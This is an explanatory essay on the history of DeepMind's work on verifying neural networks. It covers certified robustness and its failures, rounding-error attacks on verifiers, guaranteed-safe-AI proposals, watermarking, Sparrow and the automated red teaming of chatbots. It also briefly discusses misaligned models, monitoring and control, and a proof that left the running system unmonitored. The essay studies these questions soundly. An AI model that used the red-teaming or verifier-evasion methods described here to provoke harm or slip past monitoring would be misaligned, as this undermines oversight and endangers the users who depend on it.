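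Carlini and colleagues asked attackers to stay within the limits that a defense states. An attack outside those limits may show that the defense has little practical use, but it doesn't refute the defense's claim. Most of the problems below don't invalidate the proof either. Rounding errors are the exception, because they can make the claim false for the program that actually runs.

### Proofs of the wrong answer

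Robustness research usually assumes that a permitted change never alters the correct label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied cases where it does. An invariance adversarial example changes the true label but not the network's answer, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. If such an image lies inside a certified set, the certificate proves that the network gets it wrong, because it guarantees the same answer across the whole set.

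On MNIST, with ε = 0.4, an attacker can dim a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and draw a gray one, at 0.4, where the background was black. This can turn one digit into another. A smaller ε avoids the problem but leaves out harmless changes. Shifting a digit by one pixel can turn black pixels white, a change of 1. Including such a shift requires ε = 1, which allows every possible image, including images of other digits.

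A better measure of distance would place each image of a digit closer to every other image of that digit than to any image of a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone with the measure could label each new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

To alter a test digit, the researchers searched the training set for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations. They then used that image to change the original within the limit. They made 100 images this way for each limit. One researcher also altered digits by hand, in an editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labeled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people agreed on the same new one.

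| Limit on each pixel | Method | Images with a changed label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Automatic | 21% |
| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Automatic | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

They tested these images on a network that Zhang and colleagues had trained with CROWN-IBP and proved to be at least 87% accurate on the MNIST test set for changes of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic images at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the handmade images it agreed with them on 12%, about the same as random guessing. The network failed because it was stable in the way the proofs guarantee. A network that never changed its answer would get almost exactly these scores, since people had changed the labels of 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones.

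Networks without proven guarantees had the same weakness. On the automatically generated images with changes of up to 0.3 whose labels had changed, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, while one trained adversarially at that limit never did. These two figures come from only about 20 images, but Tramèr and colleagues also found that agreement with people fell across a series of networks trained against increasingly large changes.

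Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the fault because MNIST digits are all centered, upright and almost purely black and white, so crude features can predict the label. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, even after changes of 0.4, but would be of little use for handwriting in general. Rotating and shifting the training images made such shortcuts less useful and improved agreement with people, but networks trained this way against large changes still did worse than an undefended one.

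The human study covered only MNIST. For color photographs, Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier findings that a change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower curtain and that 25/255 can reliably mislead people labeling CIFAR-10 images. The DeepMind group mostly worked at 2/255 and 8/255, where few labels change. The objection therefore applies mainly to what had looked like the group's greatest success, its MNIST results at 0.3 and 0.4.

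### Who would attack this way?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that almost no real attacker is limited to small pixel changes. They found more than fifty papers on defenses that assume the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may alter it only slightly. They looked for a product whose attackers would have to make their changes undetectable, and found no convincing example.

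Real attackers can usually do more than alter an image subtly. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film it off a television, since the viewers don't mind. A spammer can design an image from scratch, and a thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything. In a popular motivating example, an attacker alters a stop sign so subtly that only a self-driving car misreads it, but the attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down. The car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway, because the wind also knocks them down.

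Gilmer and colleagues tried two cruder attacks on the MNIST network from Madry's laboratory, which nobody at the time had broken within its stated limit. When they changed the background pixels freely but kept the digit readable, the network got every image wrong. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also worked, typically within six tries, and required no knowledge of the network.

The simplest attack in their paper is to submit unaltered images and wait for a mistake. Many defenses make this easier because they lower accuracy on such images. On CIFAR-10, for example, this attack would succeed about three times as often against CROWN-IBP's best verified network at 8/255 as against an ordinary network.

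Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's own authors, disagreed with part of this argument. For security, he wrote, it also matters how easily an attacker can find an error and repeat it, and whether it works on other networks. He proposed choosing a network according to how often an attacker is likely to be present. The small CIFAR-10 networks in Gowal's comparison show how this works at 8/255. The ordinary network misclassifies 17% of unaltered images and nearly all attacked ones. The network trained with interval bounds misclassifies 51% of unaltered images and at most 68% of attacked ones. If a share p of the images come from an attacker, the expected error rates are about

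ordinary: 17% + 83% × p  and  interval-trained: 51% + 17% × p

The two are equal when p is about one half, so the interval-trained network is the better choice only if more than about half of all images come from attackers who keep to small pixel changes.

Defenders of the standard rules reply that the rules are a minimum test. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient, and point to uses outside security, such as making networks easier to interpret and adapting them to new tasks. Calling it necessary is reasonable when ε is small enough to leave every label unchanged. At ε = 0.4 on MNIST, however, complete robustness is undesirable, so it cannot be necessary.

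The other reply is that a simple problem helps researchers develop methods. Gilmer and colleagues accept this as a motive, and say that Goodfellow and two colleagues intended small perturbations as a toy problem whose solution might generalize. By 2018 the solutions had not generalized, because the best defenses were trained directly on the toy problem and remained weak against other changes. In slides titled *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow applied the same criticism to certificates, including DeepMind's dual method among his examples, since each proof holds only for its own perturbation set. The DeepMind group's later work supports the reply in a different sense, because the group reused its techniques for proving robustness to pixel changes on typos, deleted words and random networks, even though the robustness itself did not carry over to other threats.

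### Rounding errors

A proof about a network usually treats its weights and scores as exact numbers, but computers round after every operation. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and the true class's score is 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4, or 101.6, while another class scores 101. Adding from left to right, the computer gets 100.4, rounds it to 100, and does the same at every later step, so the true class ends with 100 and loses. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.6, then 101.6, which rounds to 102, and the true class wins.

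Computers round numbers to about seven digits in the format that neural networks commonly use, and a network performs millions of operations. Different software and hardware add the numbers in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different scores on different machines. Most verifiers don't account for this, and their own calculations also contain rounding errors.

Jia and Rinard turned these errors into an attack on MIPVerify, an exact solver:

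1. Take a test image that the verifier has certified and darken it until the verifier can only just certify it. The worst-case margin is then barely above zero.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted image with the lowest margin.
3. Change the pixels of that image at random by up to 0.0000002, stay within the permitted set and keep any change that lowers the margin the real program computes. Stop when the program gives the wrong answer.

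They tried this on 32 images from MNIST and 32 from CIFAR-10, with five implementations of the network's convolution layers (layers that apply the same small filter across the whole image). In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the verifier had ruled out. The most vulnerable implementation, which failed in half of its 64 cases, used the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but less precise.

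CROWN did better because its bounds are loose. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because their margins were too small. Jia and Rinard then built a network that CROWN would wrongly certify. One class always scores 0.0000001, and the other class's score comes from a ReLU that never switches on in exact arithmetic. CROWN therefore proved that the first class always scores higher. When the network ran, rounding errors could switch the ReLU on and make the second class score higher. An attacker could multiply the tiny scores by ten million to make them look normal.

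This kind of failure is probably rare for an ordinary photograph and a network that wasn't designed to cause it, since the attack needs an image extremely close to the limit of what the verifier can certify. It is more serious if a company or regulator uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from someone else, who can design it to exploit rounding errors. Jia and Rinard warn that leaving a safety margin, such as proving robustness for ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, guarantees nothing, because nobody has shown that the errors are smaller than the margin.

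They describe three repairs:

- Exact arithmetic with fractions removes rounding errors, but it is slow, and the network itself would have to run in exact arithmetic too.
- Directed rounding makes the verifier round lower bounds down and upper bounds up. This takes less computation, but the rounding allowance has to cover the particular software and hardware that will run the network. Some incomplete verifiers already do this for simple implementations.
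- Quantization restricts weights and unit values to multiples of fixed steps, so that every exact result is also a multiple of some step. If that step is 0.01 and the error is never more than 0.004, a result that should be 0.63 comes out between 0.626 and 0.634, and rounding to the nearest 0.01 restores it.

Quantization gives the strongest guarantee of the three at a practical speed, but it requires a different kind of network, and researchers had done much less work on training such networks to be robust.

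### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a much broader kind of guarantee. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Christian Szegedy, whose 2013 paper drew attention to adversarial examples. The proposal combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, and the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

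The world model is the main addition to the DeepMind group's approach. A robustness certificate relates a network's inputs to its outputs, but whether a chatbot's advice harms someone depends on what happens after the output. A proof can cover that only with a description of the consequences.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component. World models range from none, through black-box simulators, to models that follow provably from the laws of physics. Specifications range from human judges' intuitions to a complete account of what people want. Verifiers range from informal tests to short proofs that a person can read. On these scales, the group's proofs about images would rank near the top for the verifier, lower for the specifications, which are narrow and handwritten, and at the bottom for the world model.

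One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car whose specification is a ranked set of driving rules. The world model covers the road, the weather, other vehicles and people. While the car drives, a monitor checks whether the model's assumptions still hold and switches to a backup system if they don't. Engineers can require the whole car to avoid collisions without defining correct recognition of every object, which partly avoids the problem of having no formula for a sloth or a pedestrian. But a proof about the whole car needs a world model that describes the camera images a pedestrian might produce, so part of the problem remains.

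Zac Hatfield-Dodds made a general version of this objection in a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Someone who presents such a proof still has to convince others that the world model matches the world closely enough and that the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort working out directly what could go wrong. Dickson (2024) similarly argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal proof needs fully specified rules, which the real world rarely has.

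Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this argument and gave three answers. A world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. An AI system that could carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that accurate prediction is possible. And every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, but a world model at least makes them explicit.

The third answer is the strongest. The first is correct, but the guarantee can weaken quickly. If the model has a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof that a policy is safe for 1,000 steps guarantees only a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that it is. The second shows that a good predictor could exist, but the proposal also needs people to be able to check it. The paper expresses doubt that a model of human behavior could be both highly accurate and understandable, and suggests allowing for a range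 of possible behavior instead. That makes the model easier to trust, but it also makes it harder to prove that the specification is met.

Some recent objections are mathematical. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, proved that safety, trust and general intelligence are incompatible under strict definitions, in which a safe system never makes a false claim and a general one always matches or exceeds human ability. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) describes a limit on every sound verification system, however much computing power it has, because a fixed set of axioms cannot capture all the information in sufficiently complex cases. Neither result rules out a useful guarantee. Dalrymple's proposal accepts a small probability of harm, and engineers can choose designs whose properties are easy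 to prove.

### Proofs about software

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current methods cannot give strong assurances about the behavior of the most advanced AI systems. It described proving properties of the code that AI writes and of the software that contains the AI as more promising.

The largest attempt to put the proposal into practice has shifted in the same direction. ARIA, a British government research agency, gave £59 million to its Safeguarded AI program, which Dalrymple led at first. The program originally aimed to let AI run systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the agency had canceled a plan to develop specialized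 AI for this work because general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway.

Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as the program's director. Her revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for formal proof. She judged timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely. ARIA also dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems and now concentrates on cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

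This goal is narrower but has a better record. A firewall is ordinary code with a fairly clear specification. In an earlier American military program, verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a crewed helicopter. The main obstacle was the labor of writing the proofs, which AI can now reduce. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also expects AI to make such proofs practical at scale, though it ranks formal verification only ninth in importance and warns that verification cannot remove every risk.

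Proofs about software have the same weak points as proofs about images. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents built on language models, found that automatic translation of instructions into formal language usually produces well-formed statements, but they often have the wrong meaning. A verifier can then prove the wrong requirement, as happened with the MNIST digits. Companies already use only one of the surveyed approaches, monitoring an agent as it runs, and its guarantees cover one or a few steps. In one study, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably result in agents completing tasks safely.

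A proof may also fail to describe the software that runs. *Containment Verification* (2026) offers guarantees about the software around an AI agent. These hold whatever the agent intends, provided that every outside action passes through a checked boundary. But the theorem is about a simplified model of that software, not the Python code itself. The paper also describes a proof that passed every automatic check but left the running system unmonitored, because it had satisfied a safety condition without testing anything. As AI does more of the proving, Ammann expects people to spend their effort checking specifications and assumptions, and making sure that a proof applies to the actual system.

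## Why did the program lose prominence as language models took over?

Most of the DeepMind group moved away from proofs about neural networks several years before AI began to make proofs easier to write. DeepMind does not seem to have announced that it closed or reorganized the team, so the evidence for what happened comes from author lists and biographies.

ML Anthology, which indexes selected conferences and journals, lists seven papers by Krishnamurthy Dvijotham for 2019, nine for 2020, two for 2021 and one for 2022. The 2022 paper is about how people work with a model that can decline to make a prediction. For Jonathan Uesato, the index lists five papers for 2019, two for 2020 and one for 2021, all on robustness or verification. His only 2022 entry, whose co-authors include Huang, Welbl and Dathathri, is about benchmarks for harmful text. The index leaves out work that appeared only as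 a preprint, so it undercounts papers on robustness and verification as well as those on language models.

In 2023 DeepMind merged with Google Brain, Google's other large AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. The table shows what ten of the program's main researchers worked on later.

| Researcher | Later work on record |
|---|---|
| Pushmeet Kohli | Leads Google DeepMind's AI for science unit; chief scientist of Google Cloud |
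| Krishnamurthy Dvijotham | Medical AI (2023); founded an AI security research team at ServiceNow, a software company; now leads work on secure AI agents at Google DeepMind |
| Jonathan Uesato | Training language models with human feedback (2022) |
| Sven Gowal | Led the image watermarking system SynthID-Image (2025) |
| Sumanth Dathathri | Chatbot rules (2022); first author on text watermarking (2024) |
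| Po-Sen Huang | Chatbot rules (2022); text watermarking (2024) |
| Johannes Welbl | Toxic language (2021); text watermarking (2024) |
| Robert Stanforth | Medical AI (2023); text watermarking (2024) |
| Rudy Bunel | Text and image watermarking (2024, 2025) |
| Chongli Qin | Fine-tuning language models (2025) |

The entries for Kohli and Dvijotham rely on Kohli's biography on Google's research site and Dvijotham's MATS biography, neither of which gives dates for these positions. The only source for Qin's entry is a citation in *PriFT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, and it doesn't show where Qin was working.

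Some of the group kept working together. Seven of the ten, all except Dvijotham, Uesato and Qin, are among the 24 authors of one paper on watermarking text. Some verification work also continued. Dvijotham was an author of a 2023 paper on bounding the set of inputs that lead to a given output, and the publication list *Krishnamurthy Dvijotham* includes "Verified Neural Compressed Sensing" for 2024. ML Anthology's page *Bunel, Rudy* lists a 2024 journal paper on the convex barrier, though journal papers often appear years after the research.

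### Rules in ordinary English

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), by Welbl with Uesato, Dathathri, Huang, Kohli and others, was an early sign of the change. It studied ways to stop a language model from producing abusive text. Simple measures greatly improved the scores from an automatic toxicity detector, but they also made the models worse at handling text about marginalized groups or in their dialects. After the strongest measures, human raters often disagreed with the detector about the replies it still considered toxic. The requirement F ≤ 0 is hard to use here because the only F that a computer could evaluate did not match what people meant by toxic.

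Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, described a chatbot called Sparrow. Uesato, Huang and Dathathri were among the authors. The paper starts from the observation that, for many systems in use, no program can compute what the designers want. Sparrow instead had 23 rules in ordinary English, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". Training worked as follows:

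1. A paid participant received one rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and then judged whether it had.
2. In a separate task, participants chose the best of several possible replies.
3. The researchers trained networks called reward models to predict both kinds of judgment.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusted the chatbot so that the reward models rated it highly. The improved chatbot then went back to the participants.

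The rules correspond to the older program's specifications, the participants' attempts to make the chatbot break them correspond to its adversarial testing, and the reinforcement learning corresponds to its training. Nothing in the newer work corresponds to formal verification. Participants got the trained chatbot to break the assigned rule in 8% of conversations. Like accuracy under attack, this figure depends on the attackers, and more skilled participants might have succeeded more often. Glaese and colleagues chose the rules to test their method and did not consider them complete. They also found that the training could worsen bias across groups of people, which rules about single conversations do not address.

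Uesato, Kushman and colleagues studied a case where part of the specification was exact in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Their 70-billion-parameter language model solved school mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A program could check the answers but could not reliably check the reasoning, so annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions.

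One model was trained only on whether its final answers were right, and another was trained to imitate solutions written by people. Each generated 96 solutions per problem, and a reward model helped choose among them. The two had similar rates of wrong final answers, 16.6% and 14.8%. But among solutions with correct final answers, 12.4% of the first model's contained faulty reasoning, compared with 4.4% of the second's. The pendulum experiment had a similar result, since the network with the lower prediction error was the one that violated the law of physics.

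Even for school mathematics, the raters did not fully agree on what counted as a mistake. The 4.4% is an average over raters. It would fall to 0.6% if only errors marked by both raters counted, and rise to 8.3% if errors marked by either rater counted.

### Watermarks

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), the seven researchers' joint paper, presents SynthID-Text, which adds a hidden statistical signal to a language model's writing so that a detector can later recognize it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random according to a list of probabilities, and SynthID-Text changes only this draw.

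In the simplest version, the software draws two candidate tokens. A secret key and the four preceding tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores look random to anyone without the key. The candidate with the higher score wins, and a coin toss settles ties. Two different candidates both score 0 a quarter of the time, so the winner scores 1 three quarters of the time, compared with half the time for a token in ordinary text. Over 100 tokens, the average score would be about 0.75 instead of 0.5, a difference of five standard deviations. If the model assigns one token a probability close to 1, both candidates are usually that token, and choosing between them adds almost no signal. The experiments generally used a tournament with 30 rounds.

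Dathathri and colleagues proved that when each contest in the tournament has two candidates, every token keeps the probability that the model gave it, averaged over the random scores. This is because each candidate in a pair is equally likely to win. The proof depends only on how tokens are drawn, so it holds for a model of any size. Randomized smoothing had avoided the limits of verifiers in a similar way. The guarantee covers only the quality of the text, and Dathathri and colleagues say that no method of detecting AI text is foolproof. They also compared user feedback on nearly 20 million responses from Gemini, Google's chatbot, and found no loss of quality. Google then adopted the system in Gemini.

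*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) described the image version of the SynthID watermark, which had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. One neural network adds an invisible pattern to a finished image and another detects it. Because the detector is a neural network, it can have adversarial examples.

Small pixel changes are a more realistic threat here than in most of the cases that Gilmer and colleagues had considered. An attacker might try to remove the mark from a generated picture without spoiling it, to pass it off as a photograph, or add the mark to a real photograph without visibly changing it, to discredit it. Gowal and colleagues still treat adversarial robustness as only one part of security. Attackers can also try to copy the detector or extract its secrets, and a company can respond by limiting how often anyone may query it. They say that perfect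 security is impossible and that they concentrated on making the main attacks difficult and expensive, whereas in 2019 Kohli and colleagues had wanted proofs that no attack within a stated set could succeed.

Researchers applied some of the older techniques to medicine. In a 2024 paper, Rebuffi and others added images from diffusion models to the training data of medical classifiers, much as the group had done with CIFAR-10. The classifiers became more accurate on unfamiliar data and fairer to underrepresented groups. In a 2023 paper, Dvijotham, Stanforth and others addressed unreliable predictions with a system that learns when to leave a case to a clinician. In a British breast-screening program, the system produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual reading by two clinicians and found as many cancers.

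### Testing the explanations

These papers show what the researchers did next but not why they changed subject, so the explanations below are inferences.

One explanation is that the harms of open-ended text are too hard to specify. The toxicity and Sparrow papers support this, as does the disagreement over reasoning steps. Formal proof has worked well where exact specifications exist. Kohli's unit helped produce AlphaProof, a system that writes proofs in a language a computer can check. It solved three of the five non-geometry problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

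Some requirements for text are easy to state. For example, a short program can check whether a reply contains a social security number. A verifier could also use a learned toxicity detector as its specification, but it would then prove only that the detector never flags a reply. The difficulty of writing specifications for text explains why the researchers used other methods for chatbots, but not why they stopped working on image classifiers, for which they already had specifications.

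The size of language models is a more obvious obstacle. Gopher, DeepMind's 2021 language model, had 280 billion parameters, 35,000 times as many as the largest network about which the group had proved anything useful. A useful proof would also have to cover a far more varied set of inputs. A robustness proof covers slight variations of one picture, but a chatbot may give a harmful reply to any question. Production networks had been too large for the verifiers throughout the program, however, and the group had studied small ones anyway. The few verification papers after 2021 show that small networks still offered publishable problems.

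The loss of accuracy probably made verified training unattractive to product teams. The interval-trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 misclassified half of the unaltered images. Gowal and colleagues describe image quality as the main objective of teams that build image generators, and they wanted watermarking to add less than 10% to the time needed to generate an image. Such teams would have been unlikely to adopt a method that greatly reduced quality. However, accuracy can explain only part of the decline, because work also tapered off on the semidefinite verifier, which worked on networks that had not been trained for it and so did not reduce their accuracy.

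Training with human feedback produced visible gains sooner than verification did. People preferred Sparrow to simpler versions of the same chatbot, and it broke fewer rules. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, tested models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Models trained with human feedback became harder to provoke into harmful replies as they grew, while the other kinds showed no such trend. The group's verifiers, by contrast, had usually given looser bounds on larger networks. A researcher choosing a direction in 2022 could reasonably have seen more promise in human feedback because its results improved with model size.

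The comparison is limited because nobody tested human feedback and verified training on the same task, and a lower rate of harmful replies is a much weaker result than a proof. The dates also fit poorly, since Dvijotham and Uesato were already publishing fewer robustness papers in 2021, a year before the Sparrow and Anthropic results. The research behind those results would have started earlier, though, so the two kinds of work may already have been competing for the same people.

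The best-documented explanation is that company priorities changed and staff moved to other work. Leading AI companies, including Google, had committed to disclosing AI-generated content, and Google announced SynthID in August 2023. Seven members of the old group later co-wrote a paper about a tool for Google's main chatbot. Kohli's changing responsibilities are weaker evidence because he was already running the science program in 2019, one of the group's most productive years. His divided attention therefore cannot have been enough to end the work.

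A laboratory can also publish fewer papers while doing just as much research. Willison (2025) reports that Nicholas Carlini left Google DeepMind for Anthropic partly because of obstacles to publishing research after the merger with Google Brain. Carlini was not a member of the group, and it was already publishing fewer papers two years before the merger, so these obstacles cannot explain the start of the decline. They might explain why few papers on robustness appeared later.

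A change of priorities explains better than any technical obstacle why researchers converged on language models when they did. Technical obstacles mattered more after the move, when researchers could keep their habits of adversarial testing but their proof methods did not work on language models.

### From failure search to red teaming

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Saffron Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to automate it, developed at DeepMind. One language model writes questions, the chatbot under test answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. None of the ten researchers in the table was an author, but the paper's acknowledgments thank Uesato and Po-Sen Huang.

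The chatbot was a version of Gopher. The researchers first had a second copy of Gopher write half a million questions by continuing a list. The classifier rated 3.7% of the chatbot's replies, or 18,444, as offensive. The researchers then used the questions that provoked those replies to produce harder ones in three ways. They put some into the prompt as examples, trained the second copy of Gopher to imitate them, and used reinforcement learning to reward it for provoking offensive replies.

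Reinforcement learning raised the share of offensive replies to more than 40%, but 78% of the questions in that run contained the word "invisible", such as asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. To limit such repetition, the training penalized the question writer for moving too far from its original probabilities. A larger penalty produced more varied questions but fewer offensive replies. Perez and colleagues used several settings because a tester needs varied questions to find different faults and difficult ones to imitate a determined attacker.

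The method resembles the search for crashes and falls in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, but the two differ in important ways.

| | Failure search for agents, 2018 | Automated red teaming, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What the search varies | The shape of a track or a starting pose | The question that opens a conversation |
| Where candidates come from | The same distribution as ordinary episodes | A language model |
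| What counts as a failure | Hitting a wall, or a head below 0.7 meters | A reply that a classifier rates as offensive |
| What guides the search | Failures of weaker versions of the agent | Earlier failures of the same chatbot |
| Failure rate | An estimate for ordinary use | The share of generated questions that fail |

The fourth difference is that the chatbot failed often enough to provide plenty of examples without using weaker models. It gave an offensive reply to about one question in 27, while the 2018 agents failed so rarely that Uesato and colleagues had to learn from weaker versions of them.

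A classifier also detects failures less reliably than a simulator. Suppose 1% of replies are offensive, and the classifier flags 80% of these and 3% of the harmless ones. The measured rate would be 3.8%, and most of the flagged replies would be harmless. People can check the flagged replies, but they are unlikely to find the offensive ones it misses among hundreds of thousands of others. Perez and colleagues considered missed failures the worse problem, and said that nobody should treat the method as exhaustive.

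The failure rates also measure different things. Uesato and colleagues estimated the rate in ordinary use by weighting each failure by P/Q, the probability of its starting conditions in ordinary use divided by their probability in the test. For a chatbot, researchers can get Q from the language model that writes the questions, but P is the probability that real users will ask a particular question, which Perez and colleagues did not have. Suppose that questions about being invisible make up 78% of a test but only one in 100,000 real questions, and that half of them provoke an offensive reply. These questions would add 39 percentage points to the failure rate in the test but only 0.0005 points in ordinary use. A company with records of real conversations could estimate P for broad types of question, though hardly for each exact wording.

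In return, red teaming became more flexible. The 2018 method could search only for a failure that someone had already defined, and a track generator can produce only tracks. With a language model, a tester can look for a new kind of fault by rewriting one sentence of the prompt. Perez and colleagues found replies that repeated private training data, gave out real people's phone numbers or discussed some groups more offensively than others.

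### Robustness in Google DeepMind's later plans

In April 2025, Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, which had been the sister team of Kohli's group, set out its general strategy in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Rohin Shah and colleagues. The paper divides the risks into misuse by people, misalignment (a model knowingly acting against its developers' wishes), mistakes, and structural risks (which arise from the interaction of many people and systems). It concentrates on misuse and misalignment. Many of the failures Kohli's group studied, such as a classifier confusing a sloth with a race car or an agent crashing by accident, would count as mistakes.

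The plan has two lines of defense against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, including through "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people judge work that they could not judge alone, and robust training, which is the closest descendant of the group's work. The second is to monitor the model and restrict access, to limit the harm a misaligned model could do in case training fails. To counter misuse, the plan relies on testing models for dangerous abilities, securing them against theft and controlling who can use them.

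The plan would combine the evidence from its measures into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Proof is not one of the main measures, though a safety case can include a proof. A safety case can also rely on evidence that attacks on the system failed, which Kohli and colleagues had considered insufficient in 2019.
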